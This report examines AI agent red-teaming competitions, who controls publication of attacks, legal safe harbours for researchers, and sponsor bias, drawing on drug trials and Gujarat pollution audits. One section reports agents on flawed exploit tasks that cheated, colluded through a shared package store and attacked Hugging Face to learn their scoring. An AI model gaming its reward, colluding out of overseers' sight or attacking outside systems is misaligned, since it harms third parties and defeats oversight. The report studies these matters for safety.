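The usual ban on automated attacks may have kept out fewer successful attacks than one might expect. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated attacker on 29 scenarios. Each scenario was beaten by at least one person, while the automated attacker beat 69% of them. However, the automated attacker got only one run at each scenario, while hundreds of people could try it, and only one of the three people who tried all 29 did better than the automated attacker. The comparison also dates from 2025, and an attacker built on a current model would probably do better.

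Time limits can narrow a test even when its scope is broad. Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so a crowd might leave more complex risks untested. Participants in the crowd exercises they reviewed had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers had tested their models for six or seven months before release.

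The spring competition partly solved this problem by giving people a month and paying only once per behaviour and model. But this spreads effort only across the behaviours that the organiser has thought of. Feffer and colleagues suggested trying a crowd with more resources and freer instructions, which none of the six cases they studied had tried. OpenAI's $500,000 challenge on gpt-oss-20b later came close to that design. Feffer and colleagues also recommended that reports name the important risks that testers knowingly left out, which would cost almost nothing.

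Contests also favour harms that software can detect. In the late 2025 competition, 39 of the 41 scenarios included an automatic check for a particular action, such as a payment or a change to a file. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions that were clearly against the user's wishes and left less obvious cases for later work. Slightly biased advice to thousands of customers might do more damage than one bad payment, but no single reply would be enough to prove the bias.

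This emphasis is fairly new. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers by the harm they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. Agent contests have moved towards the second kind of harm, partly because agents can cause it and partly because it is easier to score.

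Singh and colleagues found that the dominant method of red-teaming is to send prompts to a finished system. They argue that testers should also examine how the organisation built the system and the conditions in which people will use it, as red teams in other fields do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that current efforts concentrate on technical flaws in models, although red-teaming began in military war games as a way to question a whole plan. A public contest can't easily include such a broad review, since a sponsor is unlikely to let thousands of strangers inspect its internal decisions. But an incident in July 2026 shows how much testing only the model can miss.

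### When the agents attack without being told to

That month, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a given flaw to break into a program. Some were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of each other in a shared store of software packages and began to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

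The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

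In July the harmful action came from the agents themselves, and it took hundreds of them several days. No outsider had planted an instruction, so this was not a hijacking. A hijacking contest needs an attacker and a harmful action that the organiser has defined in advance. The usual prize rules would not have covered the July failure, and a contestant with one simulated agent could not have found it. The causes also included broken tasks and a shared software store, which are problems with the organisation's testing as well as with its models.

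The attack overlapped somewhat with prompt injection, because the agents acted on text that other agents had written. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Training agents to distrust instructions they find might have slowed the attack. But these agents were looking for help with a goal they already had, so resistance to hijacking would probably not have been enough to stop it.

Kahn reports that the relaunched Arena requires a person to direct each agent being tested, and bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves. This is a sensible precaution, but it means contestants are supposed to stop the kind of behaviour METR studied before it gets far. Gray Swan came somewhat closer to testing for that behaviour in May 2025, when it announced a $20,000 contest about deception in models' reasoning, but participants still had to find something that would trigger the bad behaviour.

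To investigate a single incident, three people from METR spent six days at OpenAI and read private records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They used about $400,000 in free API credits, more than the entire prize pool of IPI Black. A grant or salary suits such work better than a prize, because nobody could have specified in advance what the investigators should find.

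## Who decides what may be published?

METR's three investigators read OpenAI's private records and then published their own report. Many testers have less freedom, because the organisation that pays them or gives them access also sets terms on what they may publish. It may withhold the text of an attack, the name of the model that failed, the tester's account of the work, or the whole report.

| What stays secret | Security reason | Commercial reason |
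|---|---|---|
| The attack text | Criminals could copy it | The owner can use it to improve products, and competitors can't |
| The model's name | Criminals would know which model to target | A poor result could cost sales, or the model may be unreleased |
| The tester's story | A description of the method may be enough to rebuild the attack | It may reveal a slow repair or a quarrel over payment |
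| The whole report | It may list weaknesses that nobody has repaired | It may show that a product failed |

The security reason for withholding material is strongest for the text of the attacks. The maker of ordinary software can ask researchers not to publish a flaw until it is fixed. But a prompt injection may still work in some form after a developer has trained the model to resist it, so there may never be a safe date to publish the text.

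Hiding a model's name protects users much less if anyone can buy access to the model. At HackMyClaw's cost per email, a criminal could try one attack on a dozen models for about a dollar. Security is rarely a reason to keep a whole report secret, because an editor can remove the attacks and leave the findings. The US government could have done this with its unpublished report on the CAMLIS exercise.

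### Seven models without names

When Gray Swan ranked the 22 models from its spring 2025 competition, it identified seven only by the false names participants had seen, such as Pollux and Orion. It said it did this "upon lab request". Participants made about 566,000 attempts on those seven models, nearly a third of the total, and the public can't connect those attempts to any product.

The seven anonymous models finished between ninth and eighteenth place, with attack success rates from 2.99% to 4.64%. Gray Swan named the models with the worst results, which came from Meta and Mistral. But anonymity stopped customers from comparing the seven with a named rival such as GPT-4o, which had a rate of 2.41%.

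The 15 named models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere, xAI, Meta and Mistral. None came from Google or Amazon, although *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists models from both companies among those tested. If that list is right, the other seven include at least one model from each.

Google and Amazon may not have made all seven models, and no public information shows which laboratory made each one or which laboratories asked for anonymity. The competition also included unreleased models, and a developer might want to keep an unannounced product out of a public ranking regardless of its score.

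Gray Swan says on its results page that the seven will stay anonymous "at this time", but it still hadn't named them there in May 2026, a year after the results came out. The paper's preprint has had only one version, from July 2025, and the conference version's abstract gives only the number of models. The names may be of little use to customers now, but they would still help researchers see whether one company's models have become harder to attack.

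Large competitions can do without this secrecy. In the late 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues named all 13 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the worst result, and two models from Amazon. They don't explain the change. Perhaps a developer can bargain for anonymity when it supplies an unreleased model, but has little to bargain with when the organiser can buy access like any other customer.

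### Who gets the attacks

After the spring competition, the developers that co-sponsored it got the full attack dataset, which they could use to build tests for their next models. A full dataset would include attacks on competitors' models, which helps with defence but also gives each sponsor a detailed record of its rivals' weaknesses.

The rules were narrower in the late 2025 competition. Each partner laboratory got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only UK AISI and CAISI got the attacks on all the models.

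The narrower rule protects companies from each other but makes their users somewhat less safe. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, but under this rule another developer would not get the original attacks on Opus. The two government institutes could warn a developer when an attack on a rival's model also works on its own. CAISI doesn't mention such warnings in its plans for the data.

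The public got the simulated scenarios, the testing software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 VL, or about 1% of the successful attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had not worked on any closed model, meaning one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a partner.

This was a careful choice, but it also makes the 95 attacks some of the least informative in the collection. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on weak models often rely on simple strategies that fail against stronger ones. If a researcher's new defence stops all 95, that is little evidence that it would stop the attacks that beat Claude or GPT-5.

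For the rest, the paper prints short examples of some common strategies but describes the five most reusable templates only in general terms. The description is enough for a developer to learn what kind of trick to look for, but a criminal would still have to write the attack.

### What an outsider can check

An outside researcher can run new attacks in the late 2025 scenarios against any model and see whether the models rank in roughly the same order. Gray Swan also offers to evaluate models on request using its full set of selected attacks, but the researcher then depends on Gray Swan's cooperation to get a score.

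Without the full record, outsiders can't correct the automated judges' mistakes and recount the successes. In one task in the spring competition, participants had to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One participant got the agent to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the judges accepted it. The organisers published this example and others, but outsiders can't tell how common such cases were.

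Outsiders also have to trust the organisers' account of how the attacks worked. For the late 2025 competition, a language model labelled every submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and the organisers reduced to 27 strategies. Another team might sort the same attacks differently, but it would need the texts to do that, or to find out whether participants kept inventing new kinds of attack or mostly reworded old ones.

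UK AISI and CAISI have the data for such a check, but staff at both co-wrote the paper. A university team working under a confidentiality agreement would be more independent. When the targets are simulated and the attacks are not especially dangerous, the organiser can publish everything, as Microsoft did with the attacks from LLMail-Inject.

### The terms testers accept

Under the general rules of Gray Swan's public Arena, participants may not discuss or share jailbreaks until the company has awarded all the prizes for a challenge, unless that challenge has a different rule. This keeps the contest fair, since a shared attack would let others collect the same prizes.

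Kahn reports that participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements. The customer gets much more information than the public does. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, promises transcripts that others can reproduce, judgements of severity and the raw data on attempts, which it calls "citable deliverables". A developer can therefore quote the results in a safety report, but the nondisclosure agreement may prevent a tester who thinks the quotation is misleading from saying so.

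OpenAI keeps similar control over its network of outside red-teamers. It selects the members and decides who works on what, and some take part for only five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. An outsider can't use the network to investigate a problem OpenAI hasn't asked about.

Anthropic's policy for people who report flaws is less restrictive. The company asks them not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notice from it, but supports their right to publish and says it wants only to coordinate the timing. How free they are to publish depends on how long the company can wait before giving notice, which a fixed deadline like Project Zero's would settle.

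Hyveguard, a small security vendor, gives testers almost complete freedom to publish. Its *Rules & safe harbour* lets them publish what they want, when they want. The company pays no cash but offers to write a joint blog post with them. Publicity is probably the main reward for both sides, so a ban on publishing would leave testers with little reason to take part.

| Test | Who pays | What can become public |
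|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored research | The researcher | Whatever the researcher chooses, within the law |
| Hyveguard's challenge | A vendor, without cash prizes | Whatever the tester chooses, at any time |
| ARIA's planned Arena | A government agency | All results, including transcripts, eventually |
| Gray Swan's public competitions | Developers and sometimes governments | The organiser's analysis, and participants' attacks after the prizes |
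| OpenAI's biology bounty | The developer | What OpenAI chooses to release |
| Gray Swan's private arenas | The developer | What the developer chooses to release |

In these examples, developers that buy private work get the most control over publication. The subject of the work also matters, since a working biology jailbreak would be much more dangerous to publish than a trick that makes a simulated assistant send an email. ARIA wants open transcripts from its expensive Arena, so a large budget doesn't require secrecy.

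### Testing without permission

A researcher with no sponsor has signed no nondisclosure agreement but is still subject to the developer's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that popular AI services, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the research that exposes their flaws, including jailbreaking. Under such terms, a developer can close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or take the researcher to court.

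Losing an account can be a serious penalty, because the researcher may need it for other work. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They keep most details private to protect the people involved, but one case is public. Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

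The legal risk is harder to estimate. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer misuse, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without permission or goes beyond the permission they have. It is unclear how the law applies to a person who types an unusual request into a chatbot they are allowed to use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical controls on copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes.

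AI companies have already shown some interest in such arguments. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model was hacking. Midjourney threatened in its terms to recover money from users who knowingly infringed copyright, and Longpre and colleagues say it added penalties for research into copyright claims.

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it also may not cover much AI research. A researcher who hijacks their own email agent is fairly clearly studying security, but one who tests whether a model gives biased advice may not be.

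Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond to the uncertainty by choosing less dangerous subjects, and some by sharing their findings only with close contacts. Many work on Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. This may direct attention away from the products most people use.

These observations come from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. All of them had decided to do the research, so the discussions leave out anyone the risks had put off completely. The authors would also benefit from the protections they recommend. Their evidence is enough to show that the problem exists, but not how much research the problem prevents. Most of their examples of legal threats come from ordinary computer security and social media, while their evidence about AI mainly concerns suspended accounts.

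### What a safe harbour would promise

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for AI companies. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The company treats their work as authorised and sets aside any terms of service that would forbid it. If someone else sues the researchers, the company says publicly that they acted in good faith.

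A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company agrees to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, to hear appeals and to restore any account it suspended by mistake. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the findings might be against its interests.

In return, researchers agree to test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users, stop if they come across private data and report flaws promptly. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing would be illegal. After that, they no longer need the company's approval to publish.

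The most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgment for themselves. A researcher with embarrassing findings could not rely on a promise that depended on the company's judgment, because the company could withdraw it just when the researcher needed it.

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whose accounts deserve protection. In one, universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's key, so the developer can trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. In the other, the developer publishes its criteria, answers applications within a set time and explains its decisions, ideally with an independent review of appeals. They found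 evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined.

Approval through universities would suit academics better than hobbyists. Gray Swan's best early performer, the lawyer from Melbourne, might have had trouble finding a university to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also warn that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics. An open appeals process avoids some of these problems, but it helps people only after they have lost access.

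### Could criminals hide behind it?

Developers have a reason to hesitate before promising not to act against researchers, because a criminal could claim to be one. The promise might then make it harder for a company to stop someone who was collecting attacks to use or sell.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, and that people may have to justify their actions afterwards. Someone who steals data, breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules gets no protection, whatever they call themselves. HackerOne applies the same principle in its safe harbour for ordinary security research. It excludes extortion and tells researchers to ask first if they are unsure.

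The reply works well for lawsuits, because a company can still sue a criminal once the facts are known, but less well for account suspensions. A suspension can stop an attack in progress, while a later investigation can only establish who was to blame. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish researchers from criminals without significant cost to the developer.

The present rules also discourage honest people from studying weaknesses that criminals will exploit anyway. For most research on agents, a reasonable compromise would let companies suspend suspicious accounts but require them to review each case quickly and restore the researcher's access. Advance approval makes more sense when a successful test could produce instructions for a weapon, since even an honest tester could leak them.

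### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI was the first to act, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues welcomed this but found the scope unclear. The word "academic" could exclude a hobbyist doing the same work.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper by Longpre and others, recommends that reports of a flaw also reach other developers whose models might share it. Gray Swan's results support this recommendation. A researcher who reports an injection only to the company whose agent it hijacked may leave users of several other agents exposed.

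In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Those that do agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if another party makes a claim over authorised work. The announcement is clearer about lawsuits than about account suspensions. It lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that had adopted the new terms.

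According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's policy defines good-faith research as testing information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability. That definition fits attempts to break into a system better than studies of whether a model deceives its users.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) asked for government action. It said that Congress had encouraged companies to offer bounties and protection for security research, but not yet for AI safety research. The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to describe their adversarial testing to the EU. This gives officials more information, but it doesn't protect outsiders who test a model without being asked.

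One company's cooperation may not be enough to test an agent, because agents often use services from several companies. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Gray Swan promises on its *Security* page not to sue people who report flaws in its products, but the promise excludes services run by others. An email agent might combine one company's model, another's software and a third company's inbox, and the tester would need permission from all three. Irarrázaval ran into this problem when Google suspended his agent's inbox.

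## Does the sponsor's money bias the result?

There have been too few public tests of AI agents to measure directly how funding affects the results. Better evidence comes from medicine, where companies pay for many trials of their own products, and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### What happens in drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a plausible range of 17% to 37%. If 60 of every 100 studies funded in other ways found that a product worked, about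 76 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. Industry-funded studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks on a study's quality miss whatever causes the difference. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said there was no validated way to detect it (University of Sydney, 2017).

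A sponsor can influence a study without falsifying anything. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists ways to do this, including framing the question, choosing the design, reporting only favourable results, and putting a positive "spin" on the conclusions. The review it covers found some evidence of spin, since conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies.

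The review can't prove that money caused the whole difference. A company may mainly pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work, and would then get more good results even if every trial were fair. But this doesn't explain conclusions that go beyond a study's own results.

The 27% figure from drug trials shouldn't be applied to AI agents. A drug company usually tests its own product, whereas a competition with several sponsors ranks rivals against each other, so a favour to one sponsor harms the rest. The finding about blinding is more relevant, because Gray Swan also blinds participants by hiding the models' names from them. The sponsored drug trials produced more favourable results despite good blinding.

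### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can fine a factory or cut off its electricity. The formal rules included strong safeguards. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report, but the factory chose and paid the auditor.

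Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random, randomly assigned an auditor to each, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

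Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for one kind of air pollution, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 of every 100 readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to between five and six in every 100. Factories under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

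Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at factories that had not hired them. This suggests the arrangement caused the problem, not a few dishonest firms. Because Duflo and colleagues assigned the factories at random, their study is better evidence of cause and effect than the drug review. But they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the central pool, the repeat readings or the higher pay.

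The closest parallel in AI is a private test, in which a developer picks the tester, pays for the work and can hire a different tester next time. Public competitions are less exposed to sponsor bias, because several rival developers pay and a government often helps to judge. But an organiser still wants the same few developers to sponsor the next competition.

Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to aim for, and many of their false readings fell just below it. Attack success rates have no such limit, so an organiser who wanted to please a sponsor would have little reason to invent a number and could instead choose a test that the sponsor's model was likely to do well on.

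### How the sponsors' models did

If sponsorship bought favourable treatment, sponsors' models should generally have done better than their rivals'. The spring 2025 competition results seem to fit this at first. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Anthropic's models combined and 3.1% against OpenAI's, both sponsors, compared with 5.1% against the named models from Cohere, xAI, Meta and Mistral.

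However, Gray Swan also thanked unnamed "other labs" for sponsorship, and seven of the 22 models are still anonymous, so outsiders can't fully separate the sponsors' models from the rest. OpenAI also had some poor results despite its sponsorship. Its o3-mini came 16th, and 19th with more reasoning, both times behind models from Cohere and xAI.

The timing is also evidence against bias. While the competition was running, Gray Swan announced that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined as sponsors. Anthropic's money can't have influenced the first tasks unless the company had discussed them beforehand.

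The late 2025 competition is a better test because the paper names every model and describes who did what. The counts in the table come from Dziemian and colleagues. Gray Swan kept up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, so a high count means attackers beat a model often and in many scenarios.

| Developer | Credited part in the competition | Attacks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it and suggested design changes | Claude Opus 4.5: 44; Haiku 4.5: 143; Sonnet 4.5: 150 |
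| OpenAI | Commented on the paper | GPT-5.1: 109 (joined partway through); GPT-5: 163 |
| xAI | None | Grok 4: 182 |
| Moonshot | None | Kimi K2: 211* |
| Meta | Helped to develop scenarios | SecAlign 70B: 217* |
| DeepSeek | None | DeepSeek V3.1: 253* |
| Alibaba | None | Qwen3 VL: 276 |
| Amazon | Named as a partner in designing scenarios | Nova 2 Lite: 272; Nova 1 Premier: 315 |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 344 |

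*These models can't read screenshots, so they faced eight fewer scenarios.

Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, which is the obvious reason to suspect bias. The other companies' results show little sign that influence helped, though. Meta supplied 11 of the paper's 31 authors, two more than Gray Swan itself. Meta's entry, SecAlign 70B, came from research on training models to resist prompt injection, yet attackers beat it more often than they beat Grok 4, whose developer wasn't credited with any role. Amazon's models also did badly. Kahn reports that Gray Swan helps Google DeepMind test models before release, and Google's model came last.

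The simplest explanation for Anthropic's lead is that its models were harder to hijack. The company may well have known this, and that would have been a good reason to propose a public comparison. A drug company that pays for trials of its most promising products has a similar advantage. Each result may be accurate, but the public hears more about tests that a company expected to do well on.

Anthropic still leads in figures reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another developer), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures appear to come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, so they are weak evidence that an independent tester would find the same gap.

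### What hidden names and outside judges can't rule out

Hiding names from participants limits their favouritism, and using outside judges limits the organiser's. Neither prevents bias in the earlier decisions about what to test and how to score it.

For example, the rule that most attacks had to stay hidden from the user widened the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus. After the concealment check, Gemini's rate was 17 times as high, because Opus more often revealed the attack to the user.

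The scoring rule is reasonable because a hidden attack is more dangerous than one the user notices. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for it to widen its lead. But the rule roughly doubled the gap between the top and bottom models, and hiding the models' names could not have prevented that.

The choice of models also affected the gap. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but only Opus was in the competition. Of the attacks that Gray Swan kept, far fewer worked on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google might not have come last with its newer model. Opus would probably still have done better, since only 2.5% of the attacks worked on it.

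A sponsor that knew its model's strengths could help it by arguing for one kind of test, because models can rank differently under different kinds of attack. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with attacks spread over several messages. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 7.89%, although it had been one of the weaker models in Gray Swan's competition. Cisco is a security vendor with its own commercial interests, but both results can be right, because resisting a persistent user is a different skill from ignoring instructions hidden in a web page.

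A sponsor may also benefit from familiarity with the tester. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Gray Swan trained the part of Shade that writes prompt injections by having it attack Claude models, and therefore advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models. This training probably puts Claude at a disadvantage in any single test, but it could help Anthropic in the long run if the company uses what Shade finds to train its next model. Claude might then do better on Gray Swan's tests than against attackers who use other methods. No public evidence shows that this has happened. A second organiser could check by repeating the comparison with different participants.

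A developer can also spin its results through how it presents them. To its credit, Reflection AI published a test in which five other open-weight models resisted a fixed prompt injection better than its own model, Beam, on both sets of tasks. But the report's opening summary leaves out prompt injection and highlights a comparison on harmful requests in which Beam did well. A summary can't include everything, but many people will read only that part.

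### Ties between testers and developers

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-founded Gray Swan. In August 2024 he joined the board of OpenAI, a Gray Swan customer, and he later became chair of the committee that oversees the safety of OpenAI's models. When OpenAI appointed him, it disclosed his position at Gray Swan and cited his expertise in AI safety as a reason for the choice.

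That answer is fair, since a safety committee needs people who understand attacks on models. But if the committee relies on Gray Swan's tests, its chair has an interest in the company whose work he is judging. Readers of the tests should also know about the link, but the paper on the late 2025 competition lists Kolter as a senior author from Gray Swan and doesn't mention OpenAI beside his name. The rankings don't obviously favour OpenAI, whose models finished behind Anthropic's in both competitions.

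Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also co-founded Gray Swan. In 2024 the centre's political arm sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of the largest AI developers. Critics pointed out that Gray Swan might profit from the demand for audits. Hendrycks replied that he was acting in the public interest. He gave up his shares and said he would keep advising the company without pay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

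Selling the shares removed the direct financial interest, though not the personal ties. Hendrycks later co-wrote *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Gray Swan's paper on the spring 2025 competition. This isn't improper, but it shows how few people work in the field. A rule against every past connection would exclude many of those who know how to run a good test.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, caused a more serious dispute, though it does not involve attacks. The research institute Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about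 its involvement.

Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch, said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about it. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

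In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI said this version had been adjusted for everyday use and speed, and Epoch noted that OpenAI's earlier test may have used more computing power and different problems. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy made an innocent explanation harder to believe. A public statement in November and a test on the unseen problems would have prevented most of the argument.

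### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | How it reduces bias | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing developers' money | The tester loses no income by publishing a bad result | Donors or governments have to replace the money | Developers can still withhold access |
| A pooled fund that assigns testers | No developer can hire a lenient tester or dismiss a strict one | A trustee, and fees that cover the real cost of the work | Developers can refuse to contribute |
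| Outside judges | People with no stake settle disputes | Expert time | They judge only the tasks that someone else chose |
| Publication rights fixed beforehand | A sponsor can't suppress a result after seeing it | Some developers may refuse to take part | A sponsor can still push for an easy test |
| Funding statements | Readers know about the conflict | Almost nothing | Readers can't tell how much difference it made |

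METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it does accept free access to their models and credits to run them. This is a reasonable compromise, because METR can't pay salaries with credits. But it still depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse access next time.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that works on standards for auditing AI companies. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million from foundations and individuals, including current and former employees of leading AI companies, but not executives. Staff who donate to an auditing institute probably want their employers to face more scrutiny. But many employees of AI companies own shares in them, so an institute that refuses the companies' money can still have donors with a financial interest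 in those companies.

The best evidence for a pooled fund comes from Gujarat, but copying only the fund might not work. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their system supported each other. Without repeat readings, a factory could pay an auditor on the side. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, some auditors wouldn't take them.

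Honest audits also cost more. The central pool paid about $900 per audit in the first year, while factories in the old system reported paying about $480, less than a proper audit cost. If an AI developer is offered an unusually cheap test, the tester may have left something out.

Mixing funding sources reduces bias less than giving control to someone else. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined highly cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference may partly reflect the kinds of trial that attract other funders, and 80% is still high. Successful trials also tend to be cited more than failures, so both percentages probably overstate how often sponsors get favourable results.

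The same study gives little reason to rely on publishing a trial's protocol in advance. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a public protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A public protocol stops a sponsor from changing the question after seeing the results, but it doesn't correct a question that was biased from the start. Publication rights are more useful for a different problem, reports that are never published.

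Funding statements are easy to write, but they are often too vague to show what the sponsor did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* looked at 192 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Of the 95 that disclosed industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped to write the paper.

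The paper on the late 2025 competition does better than most of those trials because it describes each organisation's contribution. But it doesn't report how much each sponsor paid or what else the sponsors buy from Gray Swan. Both would help a reader judge how much the organiser had to lose by displeasing a particular company.

Requiring audits by law does not make the auditors independent, and Gujarat's old system was also required by law. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. If a developer can choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and replace the firm the following year, the auditor will have the same basic conflict of interest as in Gujarat. The state could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors from an approved list, collecting the fees itself and paying someone else to repeat part of each audit.

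### A $200,000 competition, as an illustration

The following design combines several of these remedies. It is an illustration, with assumed costs, and not a description of any existing competition.

Five developers each pay $24,000, and a government institute or a foundation pays $80,000, so each developer supplies 12% of the money. A university holds the fund and signs the contract with the organiser. Developers have to pay before anyone chooses the scenarios, and they can't get their money back if they dislike the choice.

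| Expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prizes | $80,000 |
| Building 30 scenarios | $36,000 |
| Model calls | $24,000 |
| Judging and appeals | $20,000 |
| Organiser's fee | $15,000 |
| Independent checks | $15,000 |
| Analysis and publication | $10,000 |

A panel of five people chooses the scenarios. They might come from a hospital, a bank, a consumer group and two universities, and none can work for a developer or own shares in one. Developers can suggest scenarios, but the panel publishes every suggestion with the company's name. The panel approves 60 short descriptions and draws 30 at random for the organiser to build, so a developer that got one favourable scenario onto the list would have only a 50% chance of seeing it in the competition. The budget allows $1,200 per scenario, which is realistic only if the organiser reuses existing software, such as the testing kit Gray Swan has released.

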